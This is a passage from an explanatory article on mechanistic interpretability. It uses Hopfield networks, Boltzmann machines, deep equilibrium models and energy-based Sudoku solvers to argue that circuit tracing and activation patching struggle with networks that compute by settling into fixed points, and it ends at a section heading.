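# When circuit analysis fails: neural networks that compute by satisfying many constraints at once

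## What are circuits, and what is constraint satisfaction?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the procedure the network carries out, researchers have to recover it from the weights, much as an engineer might reconstruct the source code of a compiled program. They usually explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of internal parts and the connections between them that accounts for that behaviour from input to output.

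Circuits suit computations that proceed in steps. A network can also reach an answer by settling, where many interdependent values all shift repeatedly until they fit together and stop changing. Researchers don't yet know whether circuit methods can explain a network that works this way.

### How a transformer computes

Most circuit research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component overwrites the vector. It computes an update and adds it on, so that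 after n layers the vector at a given position is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, each a is an update from attention and each m an update from an MLP. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts hₙ into one score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and lets a late layer read directly what an early layer added. The paper also shows that the equation for a model with one attention layer and no MLPs expands into a sum of complete paths from input token to output score, with one path for each attention head and a direct path that bypasses them all. Because these paths are added together, one can study each alone and add up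 the results. Larger models do not expand so neatly, because MLPs are nonlinear, but later methods kept the idea of separable paths.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes during a run). Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the associated behaviour.

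Researchers can read activations without changing them by using probes or the logit lens, both of which take little compute. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as which digit belongs in a certain cell of a puzzle. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer to get the token that the model would predict if the computation stopped there. Both methods are correlational. A probe can succeed on information that no later layer uses, and researchers who use the logit lens assume that a middle layer encodes information in the same format as the last layer.

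Activation patching tests causes. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, replaces one internal activation in one run with its value from the other, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how far the output moves:

effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

Here M is some score of the output, commonly the gap in logits between the right answer and a wrong one.

With these tools a researcher can look for a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. An attribution graph is a circuit diagram for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one by replacing the MLPs with a more readable substitute made of sparse features, adding correction terms for the substitute's errors on that prompt, and freezing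 the attention patterns at the values they took. Freezing the patterns makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, so the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. It also means the graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. The raw graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

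Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then intervened on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output became "Sacramento". This is among the clearest examples of a circuit, because the intermediate step can be identified and replacing it has a predictable result.

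### What a circuit explanation assumes

An explanation like the Dallas one depends on the assumptions that the computation splits into parts, that only a few of them matter for a given behaviour, and that influence runs in one direction through identifiable steps.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering a network as first decomposing it into parts, then describing what each part does, then checking those descriptions. They also warn that networks do not naturally divide into architectural components such as neurons, attention heads and layers. Researchers use features to try to find more natural divisions, but current methods for finding features have little theory behind them.

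The idea that a few parts suffice has been tested most directly. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied three strict tests to six published circuits. The tests check whether a circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it leaves nothing relevant behind, and whether all its edges are necessary. The two circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model passed all three tests. Of the four discovered in trained transformers, one for continuing repeated text passed two tests, one for completing code documentation passed one, and the other two passed none. All four were still far better than random subnetworks.

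Pass-or-fail tests may be too strict. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, instead measures faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers, at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. On this measure, "few parts matter" means that faithfulness is already high for small circuits. Barez and colleagues say a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Circuits can recover more in a model designed to be sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that in one such model, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to recover 95% of the probability of the model's answer on 14 of 15 test prompts, with a median of 12 neurons. This is good evidence that small circuits can exist, but weak evidence that ordinary models have them. The choice of prompts also matters, since Lindsey and colleagues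 got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Definitions of a circuit assume that influence runs one way. Barez and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both start from a directed acyclic graph, in which no chain of arrows returns to where it began. A single pass through a transformer always meets this condition, because layer 12 cannot affect layer 5. The condition is more restrictive for a network that updates all its units repeatedly, where unit A depends on what B was a moment ago and B on what A was. Patching relies on a related assumption that researchers seldom state. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in the field, points out that a patching result identifies a mechanism only if the patched parts cover all the causal pathways and the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.

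### Constraint satisfaction on a small grid

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and rules that the values must jointly satisfy. A solution assigns every variable a value without breaking any rule. In 4×4 Sudoku, for example, the variables are the sixteen cells, the values are the digits 1 to 4, and the rules require every row, column and 2×2 box to contain each digit once.

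```
1 2 | . .
. 4 | . .
----+----
. . | . 3
. . | 2 .
```

The top right cell must be 4, because its row already contains 1 and 2 and its column contains 3. The cell to its left must then be 3, and the same kind of elimination fills the remaining cells one after another.

If we now erase the 2 in the top row, twelve cells are empty, and each has exactly two possible digits. The top right cell, for example, could be 2 or 4. In every row, column and box, each missing digit also has two possible places, so looking for the only place where a digit can go doesn't settle any cell either. But filling in any one cell determines the other eleven, and only two complete grids are possible.

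```
1 2 | 3 4        1 3 | 4 2
3 4 | 1 2        2 4 | 3 1
----+----        ----+----
2 1 | 4 3        4 2 | 1 3
4 3 | 2 1        3 1 | 2 4
```

The grids differ in all twelve cells. A published puzzle has only one solution, so its setter would add a clue here. But hard 9×9 puzzles reach positions where simple elimination can't fill any cell, even though there is only one solution.

Constraint propagation, the method that worked on the five-clue grid, uses the rules to delete values that can no longer occur, and each deletion may permit others. It never guesses, so it never has to undo a step, but it can stall, as it does once the 2 is gone. Search continues from there by trying possibilities. A backtracking program enters a tentative digit, propagates the consequences, and goes back to try the alternative if some cell has no options left. Local search instead fills in the whole grid, mistakes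 included, then keeps changing a few cells at a time to reduce the number of broken rules. Practical solvers often combine propagation with search.

### Fixed points, attractors, basins and the Jacobian

Settling needs a vocabulary for what happens when the same update acts on a state over and over. One variable is enough to introduce it. Let a number x between −1 and 1 stand for how far some imaginary solver leans towards the left-hand grid above (x = 1) or the right-hand one (x = −1), and let each step replace x by

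1.25x − 0.25x³

If x starts at 0.2, its next values are about 0.25, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.46. After ten steps it has reached 0.93, and it continues to rise slowly towards 1.

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. This rule has three of them, at −1, 0 and 1. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby states move towards. Both 1 and −1 are attractors, but 0 is not, because even a tiny push away from it grows. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end there. Here, every x above 0 is in the basin of 1, and every x below 0 is in the basin of −1. The starting states 0.01 and −0.01 therefore end at different attractors, even though they are almost the same.

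The Jacobian measures how the next state responds to a small change in the present one. With one variable, it is the slope of the update, 1.25 − 0.75x². At x = 1 the slope is 0.5, so a small error halves with every step, while at x = 0 it is 1.25, so a small error grows by a quarter. With many variables, the Jacobian is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the response of variable i to a small change in variable j. A small error may then shrink in some directions and grow in others. Ameisen and colleagues also use a Jacobian to compute the edges of an attribution graph, holding the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts fixed.

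### The task and the mechanism

Constraint satisfaction is a kind of task, and settling is one mechanism a network might use to perform it. A network might solve Sudoku by settling, but the five-clue grid can also be solved by an ordered list of eliminations, each depending on earlier ones, and a network could carry out that list layer by layer. Both methods could achieve high accuracy on puzzles, so telling them apart requires looking at the activations and how they respond to interference.

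Rhyming couplets are an example from language of satisfying two constraints at once, since the second line has to rhyme with the first and also make sense. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began, though the researchers had expected sound and meaning to converge at the last word. Steering those features changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. A candidate word comes first and the line then leads up to it, and an ordinary attribution graph can show this sequence. The team found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the tool may have missed them, or the model may have used a different mechanism.

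Settling can also serve tasks that don't look like puzzles. An old method for finding the square root of 2 starts with any positive guess x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, and the root is the fixed point. A Hopfield network, a design from the 1980s, uses settling for memory. It stores patterns as attractors and recovers a whole pattern from a damaged copy.

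## How does a network compute by settling?

A Hopfield network's energy is a single number computed from its whole state, and its stored patterns lie at low points of that energy. As the network repairs a damaged pattern, no step raises the energy. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, contrasted this design with perceptrons, earlier networks whose connections ran mainly forwards. He attributed all his interesting results to "strong back-coupling", meaning that units influence one another in both directions.

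### The energy and why it never rises

Hopfield's units took the values 0 and 1, but the algebra is simpler if each unit sᵢ is either +1 or −1. The weight w_ij gives the strength of unit j's influence on unit i. Weights are symmetric (w_ij = w_ji), and no unit connects to itself. The input to unit i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ w_ij sⱼ

An update picks one unit and sets it to +1 if its input is positive or −1 if its input is negative. If the input is zero, the unit keeps its value. Then another unit has its turn, usually in random order. The energy of the whole state is

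E = −½ Σ w_ij sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum runs over all i and j, and the ½ is there because each pair appears twice. A positive weight lowers the energy when its two units agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ. Each weight is therefore a soft constraint on two units.

To see why updates never raise E, suppose that unit k changes from sₖ to sₖ′ while the others stay fixed. Only the pairs that include k can change their contribution. Because the weights are symmetric, those pairs contribute −sₖhₖ in total, and hₖ itself does not depend on sₖ because k has no connection to itself. So

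ΔE = −(sₖ′ − sₖ) hₖ

If hₖ is positive, the new value is +1, so the bracket is 0 or 2 and the energy stays the same or falls. If hₖ is negative, the bracket is 0 or −2, with the same result. Every flip lowers the energy by 2|hₖ|, so the network can't return to a state it has left. Since N units have only 2ᴺ states, the network must eventually stop at a local minimum, a state whose energy no single flip can lower.

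The proof requires both that units update one at a time and that weights are symmetric. If two units joined by a weight of 1 start in the state (+1, −1), updating one of them makes them agree, and the network stops changing. Updating both at once swaps their values at every step, so the network alternates forever. Asymmetric weights can cause cycles even when units update one at a time. If unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite value to unit 1, the pair cycles through all four of its states forever.

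Networks can still settle without the guarantee. When Hopfield gave 30 units random asymmetric weights, most runs ended in a stable state. A few fell into a short cycle, and others wandered within a small region around one state.

### Seven units and one stored pattern

To store a pattern, Hopfield's rule gives two units a positive weight if the pattern assigns them the same value and a negative weight if it doesn't. With seven units and one pattern ξ, such as + − + + − − +, we can set

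w_ij = ξᵢ ξⱼ / 7

for every pair of different units. If k units have the wrong value, the energy works out as E = −[(7 − 2k)² − 7]/14. The table gives this energy and the input each kind of unit receives, where a positive input pushes the unit towards its stored value.

| Units flipped | Energy | Input to a correct unit | Input to a flipped unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 6/7 | none flipped |
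| 1 | −1.29 | 4/7 | 6/7 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0 | 2/7 |
| 4 | 0.43 | −2/7 | 0 |
| 7 | −3 | none correct | −6/7 |

With three units flipped, each flipped unit receives input from four correct units and two other flipped ones, so its net input is 2/7 towards the stored value. A correct unit receives three inputs each way, which cancel, so it stays as it is. The first correction takes the energy from 0.43 to −0.14, and two more bring it to −3. With four units flipped, the flipped units are the majority, so the three correct units change and the network ends at the inverted pattern, with every sign reversed.

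The inverted pattern has the same energy as the original because reversing all the signs leaves every product sᵢsⱼ unchanged. Of the 128 possible states, 64 lead to the stored pattern and 64 to its inverse. If we wanted the original, the inverse is a spurious attractor, meaning one that decodes to a wrong answer.

The rule stores several patterns by adding up each pattern's products, which makes the patterns interfere with one another. Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85% of runs reached a stored pattern or its inverse, 5% stopped very near one of these, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. He estimated that N units can hold about 0.15N patterns before recall errors become severe. With 15 patterns in 100 units, about half survived with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to quite different states.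 Later variants can hold far more patterns, and one has an update of the same form as a transformer's attention.

### How rules become weights

A designer can also start from rules instead of examples. The method is to write a penalty that is zero when the rule holds, expand it, and read off the weights. Suppose that exactly one unit in a group should be on, and let each unit v be 1 when on and 0 when off. A suitable penalty is

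(A/2)(Σ vₐ − 1)²

where A sets how much a violation costs. Because v² = v for these values, the penalty expands to

A Σ vₐv_b − (A/2) Σ vₐ + A/2

with the first sum taken once over each pair. This has the form of a Hopfield energy in which every pair has weight −A and every unit has a constant input, or bias, of A/2. A unit whose rivals are all off receives A/2 and switches on. If one rival is already on, the unit receives −A/2 and switches off.

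A 4×4 Sudoku needs 64 units, one for each digit in each cell. All its rules have the "exactly one" form, including the requirement that each cell hold a single digit. Adding up the penalties for broken rules gives an energy that is zero only at solutions. To enter the clues, we clamp their units, which means holding them fixed.

Reaching zero is harder than defining it. For a simpler version, let every cell always hold one digit, and let the energy be the number of pairs of equal digits that share a row, column or box. Recall the four-clue grid with two solutions. Joining the top half of the right-hand solution to the bottom half of the left-hand one gives

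```
1 3 | 4 2
2 4 | 3 1
----+----
2 1 | 4 3
4 3 | 2 1
```

Each column contains one repeated digit, so the energy is 4. Every row still has all four digits, so changing any cell creates a repeat in its row. No cell belongs to more than one repeated pair, so a change can remove at most one repeat. A network that changes one cell at a time and never raises the energy would stop here, before reaching either solution.

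Hopfield and Tank (1985), in *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems*, applied penalties to the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For ten cities they used 100 units. Unit v_Xi stood for "city X comes i-th on the tour", and the energy had four terms:

- (A/2) Σ v_Xi v_Xj over different positions i and j, which penalises putting one city in two places
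- (B/2) Σ v_Xi v_Yi over different cities X and Y, which penalises putting two cities in one place
- (C/2)(Σ v_Xi − n)², which keeps the total activity near the number of cities n
- (D/2) Σ d_XY v_Xi (v_Y,i+1 + v_Y,i−1), which adds up the distances d_XY between neighbours on the tour

The A, B and C terms apply to any set of cities, and only the weights of the D term depend on the map. If D is too large, the network produces invalid tours, and if D is too small, distance has little effect on the result.

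The units were graded, so each could take any value between 0 and 1. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) had already extended the theory to such units, which also always converge to a stable state when the weights are symmetric. Hopfield and Tank started the units at nearly equal values plus a little noise, because any tour can be written in 20 equivalent ways (ten starting cities and two directions) and a perfectly even start would favor none of them. Of 20 runs, 16 reached a valid tour, and about half found one of the two shortest of the 181,440 possible tours. A version whose units could only be on or off did little better than random.

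The graded states also show how the network arrived at a tour. Partway through one run, city A had activity at positions 6 and 7, while B, C and D shared positions 9, 10 and 1. Hopfield and Tank interpreted such a state as representing many similar tours at once, which the network then narrows down to one. The network did not select the cities one after another. In a later article in *Science*, Hopfield and Tank used the same minimisation principle to explain a hypothetical neural circuit that had seemed puzzling.

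### The room network

In the 1980s, psychologists in the parallel distributed processing movement applied the same mathematics to everyday knowledge. They proposed that thinking arises from many simple units working at once. One thing they tried to explain was the schema, the set of expectations that comes with a concept such as "kitchen". Earlier theories had treated schemas as data structures in memory, with slots to fill in.

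Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986), in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, built a network with no such structures. It had 40 units, each standing for a descriptor of a room, such as "oven", "sofa" or "small". Two people imagined offices, living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms and judged which descriptors applied, which gave 80 descriptions. The researchers then computed each weight from how often two descriptors occurred together:

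w_ij = ln [ P(both on) P(both off) / ( P(only i on) P(only j on) ) ]

Descriptors that tend to appear together get a positive weight, unrelated ones get zero, and ones that exclude each other get a negative weight. The network climbs a goodness function, which is the Hopfield energy with its sign reversed:

G = Σ w_ij aᵢaⱼ + Σ inputᵢ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the activity of unit i and the first sum counts each pair once. Higher goodness means that the state satisfies more of the constraints, with stronger ones counting for more.

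When the researchers clamped "ceiling" and "oven" on, the network turned on the units for coffee cup, sink and refrigerator, then small, then toaster and coffeepot, and settled into a typical kitchen. The 40 units have about a trillion possible on-off states, but runs that began with one descriptor like "oven" always ended in one of five, each a typical example of one room type. Clamping both "bed" and "sofa" on produced a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace, a room that nobody had described to the network.

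The chapter concludes from this that "Schemata are not things". The network stores only weights, and the kitchen schema is a state that those weights produce given suitable input. No single unit or small group of units is reserved for the kitchen schema. But the network does have some local structure. "Window" and "drapes" are so strongly linked that the goodness of an office is higher with both or neither than with just one, so Rumelhart and colleagues treated the pair as a small schema in its own right.

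The model is limited evidence about trained networks because its units had readable labels, and the researchers calculated the weights instead of training them and adjusted the data slightly to emphasise certain points. It shows that knowledge can be spread across weights in this way, but not that learning usually has this result.

### Boltzmann machines

A network that only moves downhill can get stuck, as the mixed Sudoku grid does. The Boltzmann machine, which David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1985, keeps Hopfield's energy but makes the updates random. Unit k becomes +1 with probability

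1 / (1 + exp(−2hₖ/T))

where T is the temperature. At a very low temperature this is almost Hopfield's rule, and at a high one it is almost a coin toss. In the long run, the network visits each state with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). For the seven-unit network at T = 1, the stored pattern is about 31 times as likely as any particular state with three flips, and at T = 0.5 it is about 950 times as likely. Annealing takes advantage of this by starting hot, so that the state can escape poor minima, and then cooling slowly. Under some conditions this finds the lowest energy of all, but Hopfield and Tank pointed out that on large problems the necessary cooling would take forever.

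Boltzmann machines also learn their weights. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, describe the principle, which they still use in approximate form: lower the energy of the training examples and raise the energy of states that the model itself favours. For a Hopfield energy, each weight changes in proportion to

average of sᵢsⱼ in the data − average of sᵢsⱼ in the model's own samples

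Learning stops when the two averages match for every pair.

### Deep equilibrium models

Modern networks can settle without a Hopfield energy. A deep equilibrium model takes an ordinary trainable block f, gives it the input x and a state z, and defines its output as a state that satisfies

z = f(z, x)

*Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) proposed solving this equation directly instead of stacking layers. The simplest solver starts from z = 0 and applies f repeatedly until the fixed-point residual, the distance between one state and the next, falls below a tolerance. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes faster solvers, such as Broyden's and Anderson's methods. Training needs only the solution, because the gradient can be computed at the fixed point without going back through the solver's steps.

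This definition specifies where the computation ends but not how it gets there. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) notes that such models have no prescribed computation graph. Different solvers can even reach different answers. Repeating the one-variable update 1.25x − 0.25x³ from 0.2 leads to 1. Newton's method, which uses the slope to jump towards a solution, goes from 0.2 to −0.018 and then almost exactly to 0, the fixed point that is not an attractor. Explaining how such a model reached its answer therefore means explaining the solver as well as the trained block.

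The design is still in use. *DEFlow* (2026) builds a reinforcement-learning method on it. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of iterations depends on the difficulty of the input as well as on the architecture, so a harder input can get more computation from the same weights.

### Minimising a learned energy

Another approach is to train a network to compute the energy E(z; x) of a candidate answer z to a question x, and then to search for a low-energy answer each time a question arrives. The usual step is

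z ← z − α∇E(z; x)

where ∇E is the direction in which the energy rises fastest and α is the step size. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, start from a rough prediction, such as random noise, and refine it this way. The energy also acts as a verifier, since a lower value means that the answer fits the question better.

Learned energies can be added like hand-written penalties. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training an energy on a single constraint, such as one queen per chessboard row, and then minimising the sum of these energies over every constraint in the problem. It also describes IRED, which learns a series of energy landscapes and moves from the smoothest to the sharpest, much as annealing moves from hot to cold. IRED solved harder Sudoku puzzles than those in its training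 data.

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone et al., 2026) applies the energy to a hidden state instead of to the answer itself. The model takes gradient steps on that state, then decodes a solution from it. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard 9×9 puzzles, it solved 99.4% with one run per puzzle and 99.9% when it kept the lowest-energy result of five runs. In a smaller model that solved 98.96%, replacing the energy steps with a directly learned update reduced accuracy to 60.05%. The model and its energy-specific training setup were otherwise unchanged. This is good evidence that the energy helped in this design, but not that every learned update would do as badly.

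Hoover and colleagues used Hopfield and Tank's energy and learned its weights from solved puzzles. Each cell has a probability for every digit, and each pair of cells has a table of penalties for every combination of digits they could hold. An added entropy term lets the probabilities stay spread out until the network settles. Training took 42 milliseconds on one GPU, and the model solved 99.996% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. The researchers did not specify which cells share a row, column or box, yet the model learned penalties for equal digits on exactly the 810 pairs that do, and zero for everything else. A version with a single hand-set penalty for equal digits, the same energy as in the 4×4 example above, solved every test puzzle.

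Sudoku is weak evidence for general reasoning, the researchers argue, because it needs only a few pairwise rules. For language, which is less tidy, *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and Saha, 2025) introduces a GPT-style model whose inference moves over an energy landscape. Under certain conditions this movement provably becomes gradient descent, but the models that met those conditions didn't necessarily perform best.

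### Which networks are certain to settle?

A deep equilibrium model is certain to converge if f is a contraction, meaning that each application reduces the distance between any two states to at most c times its previous value, for some fixed c below 1. If c is 0.5, ten repetitions cut the error at least a thousandfold, but if c is 0.9, the same reduction can take 66. Ordinary deep equilibrium models aren't guaranteed to converge, although penalising a large Jacobian during training can make convergence more reliable. A contraction has only one fixed point for each input, so it can't have several stable states to choose from, as the seven-unit network does with its pattern and inverse.

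Gradient steps on an energy can also fail to settle if they are too long and overshoot. With E = z²/2 and a step size of α = 3, a state at 1 moves to −2, then to 4, and keeps getting further away. Chen and colleagues keep their states on a sphere, which prevents them from growing without bound, but they also add noise at every step. Their model tends to settle because a term in the training loss encourages settling at correct states and discourages it at incorrect ones. Without that term, accuracy fell from 98.96% to 45.32%.

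| Network | What is certain | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | It stops at a local minimum | Symmetric weights, one update at a time |
| Hopfield and Tank's graded network | It converges to a stable state | Symmetric weights, continuous time |
| Boltzmann machine | The long-run probabilities settle, but the state keeps changing | Fixed temperature above zero |
| Deep equilibrium model | It reaches its only fixed point from any start | f is a contraction |
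| Energy-Based Reasoners | Nothing, though training encourages convergence | None |
| Hoover and colleagues' model | The energy never rises | Continuous descent without noise |

Hoover and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the procedure they used to get their Sudoku results. They ran four randomised searches per puzzle, which could move uphill in energy, and stopped when one reached an energy as low as those of the training solutions. None of these searches stopped at a wrong grid, although 51 out of about 1.2 million ran out of time. When they tested the stopping rule of Energy-Based Reasoners, which ends a search once the gradient is small, 0.21% of the grids it stopped at were wrong. A small gradient shows only that the state has nearly stopped moving, which can also happen at a spurious attractor.

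The state with the lowest energy is not always the right answer. Hoover and colleagues also trained their energy function on mazes, and in every maze they used for development, an empty board had lower energy than the correct path. The model still solved all 1,000 test mazes because it starts with every open cell switched on and turns off one dead-end cell at a time until only the path remains, which is a local minimum.

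## What goes wrong when settling is traced path by path?

An attribution graph has no loops, so it has a finite number of paths to add up. If units influence one another in both directions, a path can go round the same loop any number of times. The sum then has infinitely many terms, and it can fail to converge even when the network settles.

### The response to a small change

Suppose that a network has settled at a state z, so that z = f(z, x), and we change the input x slightly. Let b be the push that the new input gives the units directly. The units also respond to one another's changes, by amounts that the Jacobian J records. Once the network has settled again, the total change Δz satisfies

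Δz = b + J Δz

and solving for Δz gives

Δz = (I − J)⁻¹ b

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. For a number r between −1 and 1, 1/(1 − r) equals 1 + r + r² + …, and the matrix inverse expands in the same way:

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

The nth power of J sums the influences along all n-step paths. J itself contains the one-step influences. The entry of J² in row i and column j is Σₖ J_ik J_kj, which multiplies the two influences along each two-step path from j to i and adds the products.

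The terms also appear in this order as the network settles. If all the units update together, the first update after the change moves the state by b, the second brings the total change to b + Jb, and the third brings it to b + Jb + J²b. Adding up successively longer paths therefore repeats the settling process without shortening it.

Researchers use this series on graphs without loops. Ameisen and colleagues compute the indirect influence between nodes as (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where the matrix A holds the normalised edges of an attribution graph, and prune the nodes with little influence on the output. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) uses (I − W)⁻¹ to get total effects from a matrix W of direct ones. Without loops, no path can have more steps than the graph has nodes, so the higher powers are zero and the series ends. With loops, it converges only if the spectral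 radius of J, its largest absolute eigenvalue, is below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which a small disturbance grows or shrinks per update in the long run.

### Two units that support each other

Two units are enough to show the problem. Let one of them receive a constant input of 1:

z₁ = w z₂ + 1

z₂ = w z₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives z₁ = 1 + w² z₁, so

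z₁ = 1/(1 − w²) = 1 + w² + w⁴ + …

The term 1 comes from the direct path from the input to unit 1, w² from the path that continues to unit 2 and back, and w⁴ from the path that makes this round trip twice.

| w | Unit 1 settles at | Share from the direct path | Longest path needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 91% | 2 steps |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 64% | 4 steps |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 19% | 28 steps |
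| 0.99 | 50.25 | 2% | 298 steps |

At w = 0.3, "the input drives unit 1" is a good explanation. At w = 0.9, this explanation leaves out four fifths of unit 1's value, and no other single path accounts for the rest, because the contributions of successive paths shrink slowly (1, 0.81, 0.66, 0.53 and so on). With two units, it is at least possible to list the paths. In the 4×4 Sudoku network, each of the 64 units competes with 10 others, so 10²⁸ paths of 28 steps start from each unit.

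Dividing the credit among connections works no better. At w = 0.9, cutting either of the two connections between units 1 and 2 alone lowers unit 1's value by 81%, and removing the input lowers it by 100%, so the three shares add up to 262%. Small errors in the weights can also have large effects. If a researcher's substitute model had w = 0.95 instead of 0.9, unit 1 would settle at 10.26, almost twice the true value.

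None of this makes the network mysterious. The two equations describe it completely, and the matrix inverse gives its response exactly.

Training can sometimes ignore the longer paths. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) studies the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), which solves Sudoku by repeatedly updating a hidden state. HRM's designers trained it with a gradient that replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with I, which keeps only the direct path. In the two-unit network at w = 0.9, this would underestimate the response of 5.26 by a factor of about five. A training gradient can be useful if it points in roughly the right direction, but an explanation of the response can't be wrong by that much.

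The inverse can also exist when the network doesn't settle. At w = 1.1, the formula gives z₁ = −4.76, but the values grow without limit when updated repeatedly from zero. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) treats having a solution and being stable as separate properties.

The opposite mismatch, in which the network settles but the path series diverges, is more awkward for path tracing. Suppose that unit 2 inhibits unit 1, with z₁ = 1 − 2z₂ and z₂ = 2z₁. The solution is z₁ = 0.2, but the path series is 1 − 4 + 16 − 64 + …, which gets further from 0.2 with every term. If each unit moves only a fifth of the way to its new value at every step, the pair still spirals in to the solution. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), a paper on looped transformers, proves more generally that enough of this damping makes a fixed point stable whenever every eigenvalue of J has a real part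 below 1, however large its absolute value. The damping doesn't move the fixed points. A researcher could build a convergent series from the damped updates instead, but its paths would depend on the step size and so would partly describe the solver.

### Frozen and free patching

Activation patching doesn't require a list of paths, but in a network with loops its result depends on which other units are allowed to change. If we remove the input from the two-unit network at w = 0.9 and freeze unit 2 at its settled value of 4.74, unit 1 falls from 5.26 to 4.26, a drop of 1. If we let unit 2 respond, both units decay to zero, so unit 1 drops by 5.26.

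The drop of 1 is the direct effect and the drop of 5.26 is the total effect. Both are correct, but a report that "removing the input lowers unit 1 by 1" would badly mislead anyone trying to predict the network's behaviour. A researcher who stopped after ten updates would measure an intermediate drop of about 3.4.

Freezing a unit also removes every loop that runs through it. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a linear network. If we hold unit X at the value x, the remaining units settle at

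(I − W_KK)⁻¹ (x W_KX + U_K)

where W_KK contains only the connections among the remaining units, W_KX the connections from X to them, and U_K their outside inputs. No term describes influence on X, so nothing can return through it.

The direct effect may not be well defined even with everything else frozen. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) points out that the usual definition can fail when a variable influences itself. For example, the one-variable solver with the update 1.25x − 0.25x³ has three fixed points and no other variables to freeze. Self-influence is common in networks that add each update to the current state.

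Ameisen and colleagues had to make a similar choice in transformers. Their constrained patching holds the MLP outputs across a range of layers at precomputed values, so a patch has no knock-on effects within that range. Iterative patching recomputes the features and includes those effects, but its errors can cascade. They used constrained patching for most of their tests because it is more precise. They also note that it almost guarantees that the direct effects will match the graph, so the real test is whether the knock-on effects match too. Over 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence their graphs predicted between features and the measured effects. That is reasonable support for path tracing in a transformer, but in the two-unit network at w = 0.9, knock-on effects make up 81% of the response.

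### More than one place to settle

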